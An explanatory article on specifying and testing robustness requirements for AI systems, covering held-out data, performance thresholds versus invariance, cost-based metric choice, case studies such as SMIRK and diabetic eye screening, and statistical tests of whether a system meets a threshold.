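# Robustness requirements for AI systems: performance thresholds on held-out data and invariance to perturbations

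## What a robustness requirement has to state

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A robustness requirement makes this testable by stating what the system must maintain, under which changes, over which domain, and within what tolerance. For example, a hospital might want an X-ray reading system to stay as accurate on images from a new scanner as on images from the old one. To test this, the hospital has to specify how much loss of accuracy it permits. An email provider might want a spam filter to give the same verdict when a message contains a typing error, but it has to define "typing error", which could mean one swapped letter or ten.

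### Models, held-out data and changed inputs

Most such systems contain a trained model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers give a training algorithm many inputs with the right answers, such as X-rays with a doctor's diagnosis, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. A good fit to the training examples is weak evidence that the model will work on new inputs, because the fit may depend on patterns that happen to appear only in those examples. Developers therefore keep some labelled data, called held-out data, away from training and tuning and use it only to judge the finished system.

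The names for held-out data are easy to misread because "validation" has two meanings. In machine learning, developers usually split their data into training data for fitting models, validation data for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and test data for a final estimate of the error (Freiesleben and Grote, *Beyond generalization*, 2023). Engineers use "validation" to mean confirming by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "validation" in the engineering sense, but uses "validation data" for the samples that assess a candidate model and "test data" for those that assess the final one. A reader who knows only the engineering sense could easily take "validation data" to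 mean the data for the final check. But in a contract, a promise of 95% accuracy "on validation data" could refer to the data that developers used to pick their best model, and that figure will tend to overstate how well the model performs.

A metric turns the system's answers on held-out data into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Medical tests more often use sensitivity, the share of ill people the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

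Two kinds of change can make a system perform worse than it did on held-out data. A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as added noise, lower light or a rewording, so each changed input can be compared with its original. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many of the images in Thai clinics because the lighting was poor. They also cite a pneumonia model that owed its good results partly to hooks at the edges of the X-rays. Held-out images from the same hospitals would presumably have had the same hooks, so testing on them would not have revealed the problem.

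### Why nobody can test "any circumstances"

The 2021 report by ISO/IEC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". A note adds that these circumstances go beyond input data to include problems such as hardware failure. European standards bodies adopted the full text in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The draft of a later part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), keeps the definition but adds that several related properties underlie this general goal.

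The sentence is harmless as a description of an ideal, but it fails as a requirement because the list of circumstances is endless and a tester can try only some of them. The 2021 report concedes that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. More testing would not solve the problem. Freiesleben and Grote point to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that any given model does worse on some distribution of inputs, so no amount of good engineering can meet the requirement as literally stated.

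A more modest-looking requirement also fails. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) considers a system that reads handwritten digits and must keep its answer whenever a realistic image changes by less than some fixed small amount. An image that the system reads as a 2 can be morphed into one that it reads as a 7 through a series of realistic images, each within the permitted distance of the one before. Because the system must give each image the same answer as the one before, it must read the last image as a 2, which contradicts its reading of that image as a 7. Only a system that gives every image the same answer can meet the requirement.

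The argument works only if such a chain of realistic images exists, which is plausible for handwriting and less obvious for other inputs. (Hornischer's main theorem drops this assumption and relies on four general principles about trustworthy behaviour.) Where the assumption holds, a usable requirement has to allow for a boundary between answers, for instance by exempting inputs close to it or accepting some rate of failure.

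Vaguer wording does not solve the problem. The 2021 report rejects the goal that a network be robust to inputs dissimilar to its training data as not well defined, because the same network could comply fully or not at all depending on which dissimilar inputs a tester picks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of robustness either. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) summarised around 370 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined", with subfields approaching it from different viewpoints.

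### The parts of a testable requirement

Freiesleben and Grote offer a way of organising all this. On their analysis a claim of robustness has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, usually the system's performance in use. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the lighting or the patient population. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust when no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

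d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures the difference between two values of the target, and do(M = m) means someone sets the modifier M to m without directly changing anything else.

One of their running examples, a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, shows how the parts work together. The figures here are invented. Suppose the model is 92% accurate on images from the machine its developers used. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the X-ray machine, the domain is three other machines that a hospital group owns, and the tolerance is three percentage points. On the three machines, the model turns out to be 92%, 91% and 87% accurate. The average loss is two points, which is within the tolerance, but the model still fails because the condition covers every member of the domain and the loss on the third machine is five points. Freiesleben and Grote stress that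 every scenario within the domain has equal standing, however rare. Anyone who wants to weight scenarios by how often they occur needs a different requirement and has to state it explicitly.

The scheme leaves two gaps when used to write requirements. The first concerns the word "domain". Freiesleben and Grote use it for a range of changes, while standards writers use it for the inputs and conditions that a system is meant to handle, its domain of use. A requirement has to specify both. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical words borrowed from English fall inside its domain of use, but Austrian German falls outside. A buyer may want to know how the recogniser performs with Austrian speakers, but a poor result there does not mean that it fails at its intended task. The frequency of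 each kind of input also matters. If the intended users are half men and half women but 80% of the actual users are men, measured performance can change even if all the voices are of familiar kinds.

The other gap is that the condition limits only how far performance may fall from its starting level, so a model that is right 55% of the time under all conditions would pass. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by treating good performance under unchanged conditions as a precondition. In a written requirement, it is safer to state the minimum explicitly.

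Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the scheme to two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what. Answering the first requires choosing a metric, and the right metric depends on which errors do the most harm. For a filter that picks out videos safe for children, they would accept losing many harmless videos as long as hardly any harmful ones get through. For a system that detects shoplifters, they would accept false alarms in order to miss few thefts. A requirement to maintain "performance" doesn't specify which errors to limit in either system. The first question also covers how much change in performance is tolerable, which varies with the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

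According to Tamponi and colleagues, the second half of the requirement, what the system must be robust to, depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. Images are subject to noise, blur and weather, and text to typing errors, substituted words and changes of style. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks that an epidemiologist's forecasting model may never face.

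### Two medical image classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues support their argument with two similar systems. Both are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, built to detect disease in medical images. The developers scored both by AUROC, roughly the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

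The kidney cancer system comes from Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained it to tell three subtypes apart using tissue slides from 897 patients in an American cancer archive. On slides from 249 patients in Aachen, it reached an AUROC of 0.960. They then attacked it with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that an attacker searches for because they make the system fail. Their main method adjusts the pixels step by step in whichever direction most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change under a set limit. At low, medium and high attack strength, the AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429. Human observers began to notice the noise only at more than a hundred times the strength of the strongest of these attacks.

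In *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) trained a system on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on held-out images from that hospital and on a large American dataset, without any adversarial attack. According to *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, the AUROC was 0.85 on the Shenzhen images and 0.70 on the American ones. Some of that drop may be due to differences in labeling rather than in patients or scanners. The Shenzhen set contains confirmed tuberculosis, while the American labels mark features associated with the disease, so what counted as a correct answer differed somewhat between the two tests.

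The same metric was thus used for two different requirements, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. The kidney system had scored high when moved from an American archive to a German hospital, so it would have met a requirement about new hospitals, but invisible noise then brought its score below chance. Results do not even carry over between similar tasks. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues applied the same attack, at the same strengths, to a network of the same design for stomach cancer, the AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and finally 0.000.

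The comparison does not establish that each team tested for the right thing, because which perturbations belong in a requirement is a judgement about the conditions of use. Tamponi and colleagues consider tampering a plausible risk in digital pathology and a change of population the likely problem for chest X-rays. Yet someone could also tamper with an X-ray, and a pathology system will be used on new populations.

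### Thresholds and invariance

A robustness requirement usually takes one of two forms. One is a performance threshold on held-out data, the lowest acceptable value of a metric. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), an international study, measured a system against World Health Organization targets. Stated as a requirement, those targets mean that on X-rays from the intended population, the system must flag at least 90% of people with tuberculosis and clear at least 70% of those without it. Statistical methods determine how many X-rays are needed to show that a system meets the requirement.

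The other form is invariance, which the ISO standards call stability. It requires the output to stay the same when a specified perturbation changes the input. For example, a test in the 2025 ISO/IEC draft requires that swapping neighbouring characters at random in a text must not change the system's output. Exact definitions need more care, because some perturbations should change the output, within limits.

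A performance threshold and an invariance requirement cannot replace each other. A threshold applies to average performance, which can be high even when imperceptible changes to the input overturn individual answers, as happened with the kidney cancer network. A system that calls every X-ray healthy is perfectly invariant but useless.

### The case for a single definition

Some people reasonably want one general definition of robustness and one measure that would apply to every system. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, for example, argues that relying on task metrics such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a framework derived from a general theory of model validation. A common measure would let a buyer or a regulator compare systems directly. It would also make it harder for developers to choose a metric, perturbations and a tolerance that their system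 already passes. Tamponi and colleagues themselves worry about arbitrary choices of this kind.

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft is only a partial safeguard. Organisations would have to specify perturbations and thresholds in advance and justify them in writing. But a developer who sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, in light of a baseline evaluation of the system's performance. This is a reasonable concession to engineering practice, but it could also let developers tailor the threshold to the system, as critics fear.

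Still, a universal measure would fix only how to score a system under a given change. Somebody would still have to choose the change, and the kidney and tuberculosis tests made different choices. Two tuberculosis readers can be compared without a universal definition if both are tested with the same metric, perturbations and tolerance. If someone other than the developer sets these, it becomes much harder to tailor the test to a particular system. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar approach for European standards, with shared terms across fields and specific provisions for each one.

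## Setting the acceptable level of performance

A threshold such as 93% accuracy depends on decisions about harm. Whoever sets it has to list the ways the system can be wrong and how much damage each does, choose a metric that counts the damaging errors, decide how many of them are acceptable, and state what happens if the system falls short. People can easily pick a number without taking these steps, because every test produces an accuracy figure whether or not accuracy matters for the application.

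### From harms to a metric

SMIRK is an experimental emergency brake for cars that runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network decides from camera images whether an object is a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

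They began with the hazards of missing a pedestrian and of "ghost braking" for something that is not one. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe, but it can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Because neither error was negligible, they set a separate limit for each.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between types of error. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that a system can satisfy a criterion based on one measure and still behave in unintended ways. Even errors of the same type can differ in harm. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, yet accuracy counts each as one mistake. The requirement for a model can also be less strict if a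 clinician checks its outputs or a conventional component does the same job.

Some metrics also depend on who takes the test. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested AEYE-DS, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In their first study, it had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, but 60% of the people it flagged had the disease, because the disease was present in 12.3% of participants. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would rise to about 77% in a population where 24% had the disease. A requirement for this share therefore has to specify how common the disease is.

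### A cancer screen and a spam filter

A small calculation with invented figures shows how costs determine the metric. Suppose a cancer screen examines 1,000 people, ten of whom have cancer. A missed cancer costs 200 units of harm and a false alarm costs one. A spam filter handles 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Losing a genuine message costs 50 units, and letting a spam message through costs one. In both cases:

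total cost = (positives × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss) + (negatives × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm)

For the filter, a "positive" is a spam message. Now compare two models in each application:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Cancer screen: accuracy | 90% | 98.6% |
| Cancer screen: total cost | 299 | 810 |
| Spam filter: accuracy | 90% | 79.5% |
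| Spam filter: total cost | 2,550 | 450 |

Model A is better for the cancer screen and Model B for the spam filter, but choosing by accuracy would give the wrong model in both cases. The screen needs a threshold on sensitivity, and a looser one on specificity to limit false alarms. The filter needs a strict limit on the share of genuine mail it marks as spam.

To turn this into a threshold, suppose that each operator accepts a total loss of 400 units. If the screen has a specificity of 90%, false alarms account for 99 units. That leaves 301 for missed cancers, or about 1.5 of the ten, so sensitivity must be at least 85%. If the filter catches 60% of spam, the spam it lets through accounts for 200 units, which leaves room to lose four genuine messages in 500. Its specificity must therefore be at least 99.2%. Model B is the better filter, but it does not meet this threshold.

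The relative harm of each kind of error also determines when a model should raise an alarm. If its probabilities are accurate, the cancer screen should flag anyone whose chance of cancer exceeds 0.5%, because a missed cancer is treated as 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The spam filter should remove a message only if it is at least 98% likely to be spam. Developers can change this cut-off after training, so a test result applies only to the cut-off used in the test. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's cut-off at a confidence of 0.448, which kept false detections to 0.1% of images in their development data.

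### Where the acceptable level comes from

One way to set a ceiling such as 400, which the arithmetic does not supply, is to start with an acceptable failure rate for the whole system and divide it among the components. In civil aviation, a failure with slight effects may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to a system that alerts pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A safety assessment allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so the acceptable rate per sign is half that, or 2 in 10,000.

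It is harder to turn this budget into a requirement for the neural network, which looks at single images. The system takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them produce a detection. Suppose that six are enough and that misses in different images are independent. The network could then miss 12% of images, and the chance of overlooking a sign would still be under 2 in 10,000. But low sun or a dirty lens can spoil all 12 images at once. If every miss affected all 12 images, the network could miss only 0.02% of images. The same budget can therefore lead to requirements on the network that differ by a factor of 600. Pai notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to derive valid model requirements from such a budget.

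*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, points out that a system can meet the total even when one component exceeds its allowance, because another uses less than its own. The system may then fail when someone replaces the better component with one that only just meets its allowance.

Human performance is a more intuitive standard, but often a vague one. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes for diabetic disease had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73%, so "as good as a specialist" could mean any of these. People often leave the standard for drivers and doctors to professional judgement, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that when a model takes over the decision, somebody has to interpret the tolerable risk at the design stage.

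A developer can instead require the new system to match the device it replaces. This gives a concrete threshold, but it carries over the old device's weaknesses and can rule out worthwhile trade-offs. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a successor to the eye-disease system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested. The successor uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put its sensitivity at 81% and its specificity at 82%, both lower than the original's, so a requirement to match the original would exclude it. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so a less accurate device that reached more of them might find more disease.

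A legal minimum has the advantage that developers cannot negotiate it for each product, but there may be no number to use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) concludes that none of the main regulatory frameworks for AI defines acceptable risk in quantitative terms. Where a figure exists, it has to cover many products, so it cannot reflect the consequences of errors in each one.

### Requirements for detecting pedestrians

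In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. They turn this into two performance requirements for the model. It must locate a specified feature to within 5 pixels in every frame, and it must detect the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A tester can check the first requirement directly on images, although 5 pixels cover more road when the person is further away.

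The component must also meet two robustness requirements. It must perform as required across the defined range of lighting conditions, and it must identify a person whatever their pose relative to the camera. The lighting requirement sets no number of its own, but the words "as required" extend the performance thresholds to every lighting condition in the range. The pose requirement includes no tolerance, so if it is read literally, missing one person in an unusual pose violates it.

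Borg and colleagues adapted these for SMIRK, which they designed for clear daytime weather on rural roads with at most one pedestrian. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 held-out images. They tested the network both alone and with an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data:

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
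|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector brought them within the limit, but the detector also rejected some real pedestrians, and the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose about eighteenfold. If the requirements had only limited false detections, adding the detector would have looked like an improvement with no drawbacks.

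The 93% requirement uses the word "accuracy", but the test divided the number of detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The full system found 98% of the pedestrians present within 80 metres. A more serious problem is that the written requirement on runs of five images allows 1% of runs to contain two or more misses, while the test allowed 3%. The full system had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but did not meet the written requirement.

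The robustness requirements covered pose, size and appearance, again without numbers, and Borg and colleagues checked them by comparing results across subgroups. The system did well on most subgroups. But when pedestrians were only partly in view at the edge of the image, the full system missed 22% of them. Only 1,031 images showed such pedestrians, so they barely affected the average. The team recorded this as a known weakness and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. SMIRK would have failed if they had applied the 7% limit on misses to each subgroup.

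A requirement also needs a stated consequence if the system fails to meet it. Developers can retrain the model, collect more data, add a safeguard, narrow the domain of use or abandon the release. Hawkins and colleagues also allow them to reconsider the requirement, which is sometimes sensible but can lead developers to change the limit to fit the result. In SMIRK, the anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

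### Two trials for diabetic eye disease

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR, a system that examines retinal photographs and decides without a doctor whether a patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease. Before the trial, they set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. They treated sensitivity as the safety criterion because a missed patient may not get treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary referral, but a specialist sees the patient before any treatment.

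The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 had fully analysable results. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The reported sensitivity was 87.2%, and the reported specificity, corrected for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, was 90.7%. Both exceeded the goals, but the formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but not one slightly below 85%.

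The result also depends on how one counts patients who got no result from the system. It rejected the images of 33 people as too poor to read, and ten of those people had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%, below the goal. If the clinic refers everyone without a result to a specialist, sensitivity is 88%, and specificity before the correction falls from 89.5% to 86%. Anyone setting a threshold for a system that can decline to answer has to specify how to count these cases.

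Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, set different goals for the same disease, 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. If 12.3% of a population has the disease, a device that just met these goals would miss about four more patients per 1,000 people than one that just met the IDx-DR goals, but would make about 39 fewer unnecessary referrals. The two sets of goals are equally good if missing one patient is as bad as making about eleven unnecessary referrals. If missing a patient is worse than that, the IDx-DR goals are better.

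The estimated sensitivity (92% to 93%) and specificity (89% to 94%) of AEYE-DS exceeded the goals in all three studies. In the third study, however, the confidence intervals started at 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity, both below the goals. That study therefore passes only if the goals apply to the estimates rather than to the lower ends of the intervals.

### Absolute thresholds and limits on the drop

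All these figures are absolute thresholds, whereas the tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme limits how much performance drops between normal and changed conditions. If P₀ is performance under normal conditions and P₁ is performance under changed conditions, an absolute threshold τ requires P₁ ≥ τ, while a drop limit α requires P₀ − P₁ ≤ α.

Suppose a pedestrian detector must find at least 85% of people in fog, and its detection rate may drop by at most three percentage points from clear weather to fog. A model that finds 62% of people in clear weather and 60% in fog meets the drop limit, although it misses four in ten people in fog. A model that finds 96% in clear weather and 90% in fog meets the absolute threshold but fails the drop limit, even though it is safer than the first model for people crossing the road in fog.

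IDx-DR met its absolute performance goal in clinics but would have failed a five-point limit on the drop from laboratory results. Its sensitivity in clinics was ten points lower than the 97% that an almost identical system had reached on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard, so not all of it was a loss of performance.

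A limit on how far performance may drop is still useful as a warning. A large drop in light fog suggests that the model relies on details that fog obscures, and that it may do much worse in thick fog. Combined with a minimum score for normal conditions, the limit also implies an absolute threshold. For example, a model that must score at least 93% in normal conditions and may lose at most three percentage points must score at least 90% under the changed conditions.

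### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

These cases give some support to the worry that developers tailor thresholds to their own systems. SMIRK's 93% came from the illustrative example by Hawkins and colleagues. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not calculate it from the harm of missing a pedestrian. They did use braking distances to check another figure, the four seconds before a collision at which the system must react. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues criticise earlier eye-disease systems for falling below "the meaningful threshold of 90%", although their own preset goal for sensitivity was 82%.

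Developers can set performance thresholds before testing. In the IDx-DR trial, an independent company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the manufacturer until the data were final. For the handheld successor, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the goals and statistical tests were publicly registered, although this happened on 29 March 2023, almost four weeks after enrolment began. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before testing, so that anyone could repeat the test against the same figure. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification scheme that ties minimum performance to risk and tests it on independently sampled data.

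Setting the threshold early prevents developers from fitting it to the result, but the threshold can still be wrong. A written justification shows which assumptions matter. In the cancer example, Model A is the better choice as long as a missed cancer is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree about whether the figure should be 100 or 500 can still agree on the model. The minimum sensitivity depends much more on that figure. Lowering it from 200 to 100 reduces the minimum sensitivity from 85% to 70%, so a reviewer should first ask how the figure of 200 was chosen.

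## Testing a threshold on held-out data

A system that scores 94% on held-out data may still fall short of a 90% threshold. The threshold applies to everything the system will process in use, but the score comes from one sample, and another would have given a somewhat different score. A tester therefore has to establish which inputs the sample represents and how much of the score could be luck.

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has a certification scheme that addresses both problems. As Schweighofer and colleagues describe it, the scheme combines risk-based performance requirements and tests on independent samples with a statistical definition of the system's application domain. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) proposed this combination. The certificate confirms that a system meets the company's own catalogue of criteria, but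 it is not an accredited or legally required approval.

### What the sample represents

The definition of the application domain has three parts. It describes how the inputs arise and the setting in which the system operates. It lists technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings. It also gives a procedure for drawing independent samples, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. The sampling procedure determines the reference distribution, which is the assumed frequency of each kind of input.

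Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. A system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly has an accuracy of 80% if testers pick parts at random from production, but 50% if they pick equal numbers of each colour. To reach 80% on the equal sample, it would also have to get 60% of the red parts right. Accuracy on the random sample estimates how often the system will be right in production. The equal sample exposes the weakness on red parts, but it gives them more weight than they have in production, which may be undesirable if red parts are very rare. Testers can get a realistic overall figure and still catch the weakness by keeping the production mix for the overall figure and setting a separate minimum accuracy for each colour.

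The mix of classes in the test data can decide whether a system passes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs and is sold as 90% accurate. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could get this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real frequencies, but weighting reduces precision. With only 100 dogs among the 1,000 images, the weighted figure is about as uncertain as one from 335 images chosen at random.

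A written definition also leaves room for interpretation. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would understand the text. Two auditors could still draw somewhat different samples, but the mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues report from audits are more basic. Some developers train and test a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it is meant for all of Europe. Others use image filters to imitate operating conditions instead of collecting images under the real ones.

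### Ruling out luck

Suppose the threshold is an accuracy of 0.90 and the system gets 94 of 100 independent samples right. Let θ be its true accuracy, the share of all inputs from the reference distribution that it would get right. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: θ ≤ 0.90 (the system does not exceed the threshold)

H₁: θ > 0.90 (the system exceeds the threshold)

Schweighofer and colleagues, who use this example, write the hypotheses with the observed accuracy in place of θ. But the observed accuracy is known to be 0.94, and only the true accuracy is uncertain.

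The tester assumes that H₀ is true, takes the case most favourable to the system, θ = 0.90, and calculates the chance of a score at least as good as the one observed. With independent samples, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution:

P(94 or more correct) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 94 to 100, = 0.117

Suppose a system must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94 of 100 held-out samples right. A system with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. This probability is the p-value. The usual limit is 5%, so the system does not pass. If it gets 188 of 200 samples right, the observed accuracy is still 94%, but the p-value is 3.2% and the system passes.

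A good system can fail this test, especially when the sample is small. With 100 samples, it takes 96 correct answers to pass, and a system with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only 28% of the time. With 200 samples it would pass 58% of the time, and with 400 almost 90%. Developers of good systems therefore have a reason to pay for larger samples, yet Schweighofer and colleagues list test sets that are too small among the typical findings of their audits. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the body formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, points evaluators to power analysis, which is the name for this kind of calculation.

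Some testers simply compare the score with the threshold. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft does this in its two main tests, which measure the performance drop and the failure rate. A system counts as robust if the measured figure is below the threshold. The draft sets no sample size or confidence level for either test. If accuracy were tested the same way, with a 90% threshold and 100 examples, a system whose true accuracy was just under 90% would score above the threshold about 45% of the time.

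A confidence interval is more informative than a pass alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals over significance tests for this kind of evaluation. In the example, the 95% interval for true accuracy starts at 88.5% with 100 samples and at 90.4% with 200, so the system that passed did so narrowly.

The interval also has to match the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is broader because it has to account for which questions were chosen. A performance threshold for use concerns the wider population, so it requires the broader interval.

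### How many tests without a failure

For rare failures, testers often ask how many tests in a row a system has to pass. If it fails on each input with probability f, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, n must be large enough to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

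The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming book, uses the same reasoning to decide how long to run a program before believing that a bug is gone. By this reasoning, the aircraft system that may miss 2 no-entry signs in 10,000 would need to detect about 15,000 signs in a row. The 12 images of one sign would count as a single test.

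A tester can allow for one failure, but then needs about 4,740 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to choose this plan before testing begins. Someone who starts with 2,995 tests and adds more only after seeing a failure gets two chances to pass, which raises the overall risk of a false pass above 5%.

Zero-failure tests also often reject systems that meet the requirement by a small margin. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the true rate is half that, the system has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the sample size that keeps both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rare. A tester needs about 31,500 cases, ten times as many, to hold the risk of accepting a system at the limit and the risk of rejecting this better one to 5% each.

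### Several requirements, several versions

Most systems have to meet more than one requirement. At the 5% level, a system that just misses a requirement has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If it just misses ten requirements and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests uses a level of 0.5% and the chance of at least one false pass falls to 4.9%. This makes each test harder to pass. For a threshold of 0.90, the system would need 191 correct answers out of 200 instead of 188.

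Schweighofer and colleagues want the 5% limit to cover all requirements together. This makes sense if a developer can advertise each pass separately. If a certificate depends on passing all ten tests, however, the correction matters less than one would expect from the 40%. A system that misses even one requirement has to pass that test by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening however many other tests there are. The bigger problem is then that good systems are rejected. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all of them only 35% of the time, and the correction lowers this further.

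Correcting for multiple tests is essential when developers can retest until a version passes. A test result applies only to the model tested, so an updated model needs a new test. If ten versions all just miss the threshold and each is tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one falsely passes. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two procedures. In fixed sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 5% level, but after one failure no later version can pass. The fallback procedure allows later versions to pass after a failure. Testers might divide the 5% equally among five planned versions. If version 1 passes at the 1% level, they add its share to version 2's and test version 2 at the 2% level. If version 1 fails, its share is lost and they test version 2 at the 1% level.

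### Leakage from the training data

All these calculations assume that the test data are independent of the training data. Leakage breaks this assumption by giving the model information it will not have in use. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The developers split the images at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, so X-rays of the same patient could end up in both sets. The model memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the model performed worse.

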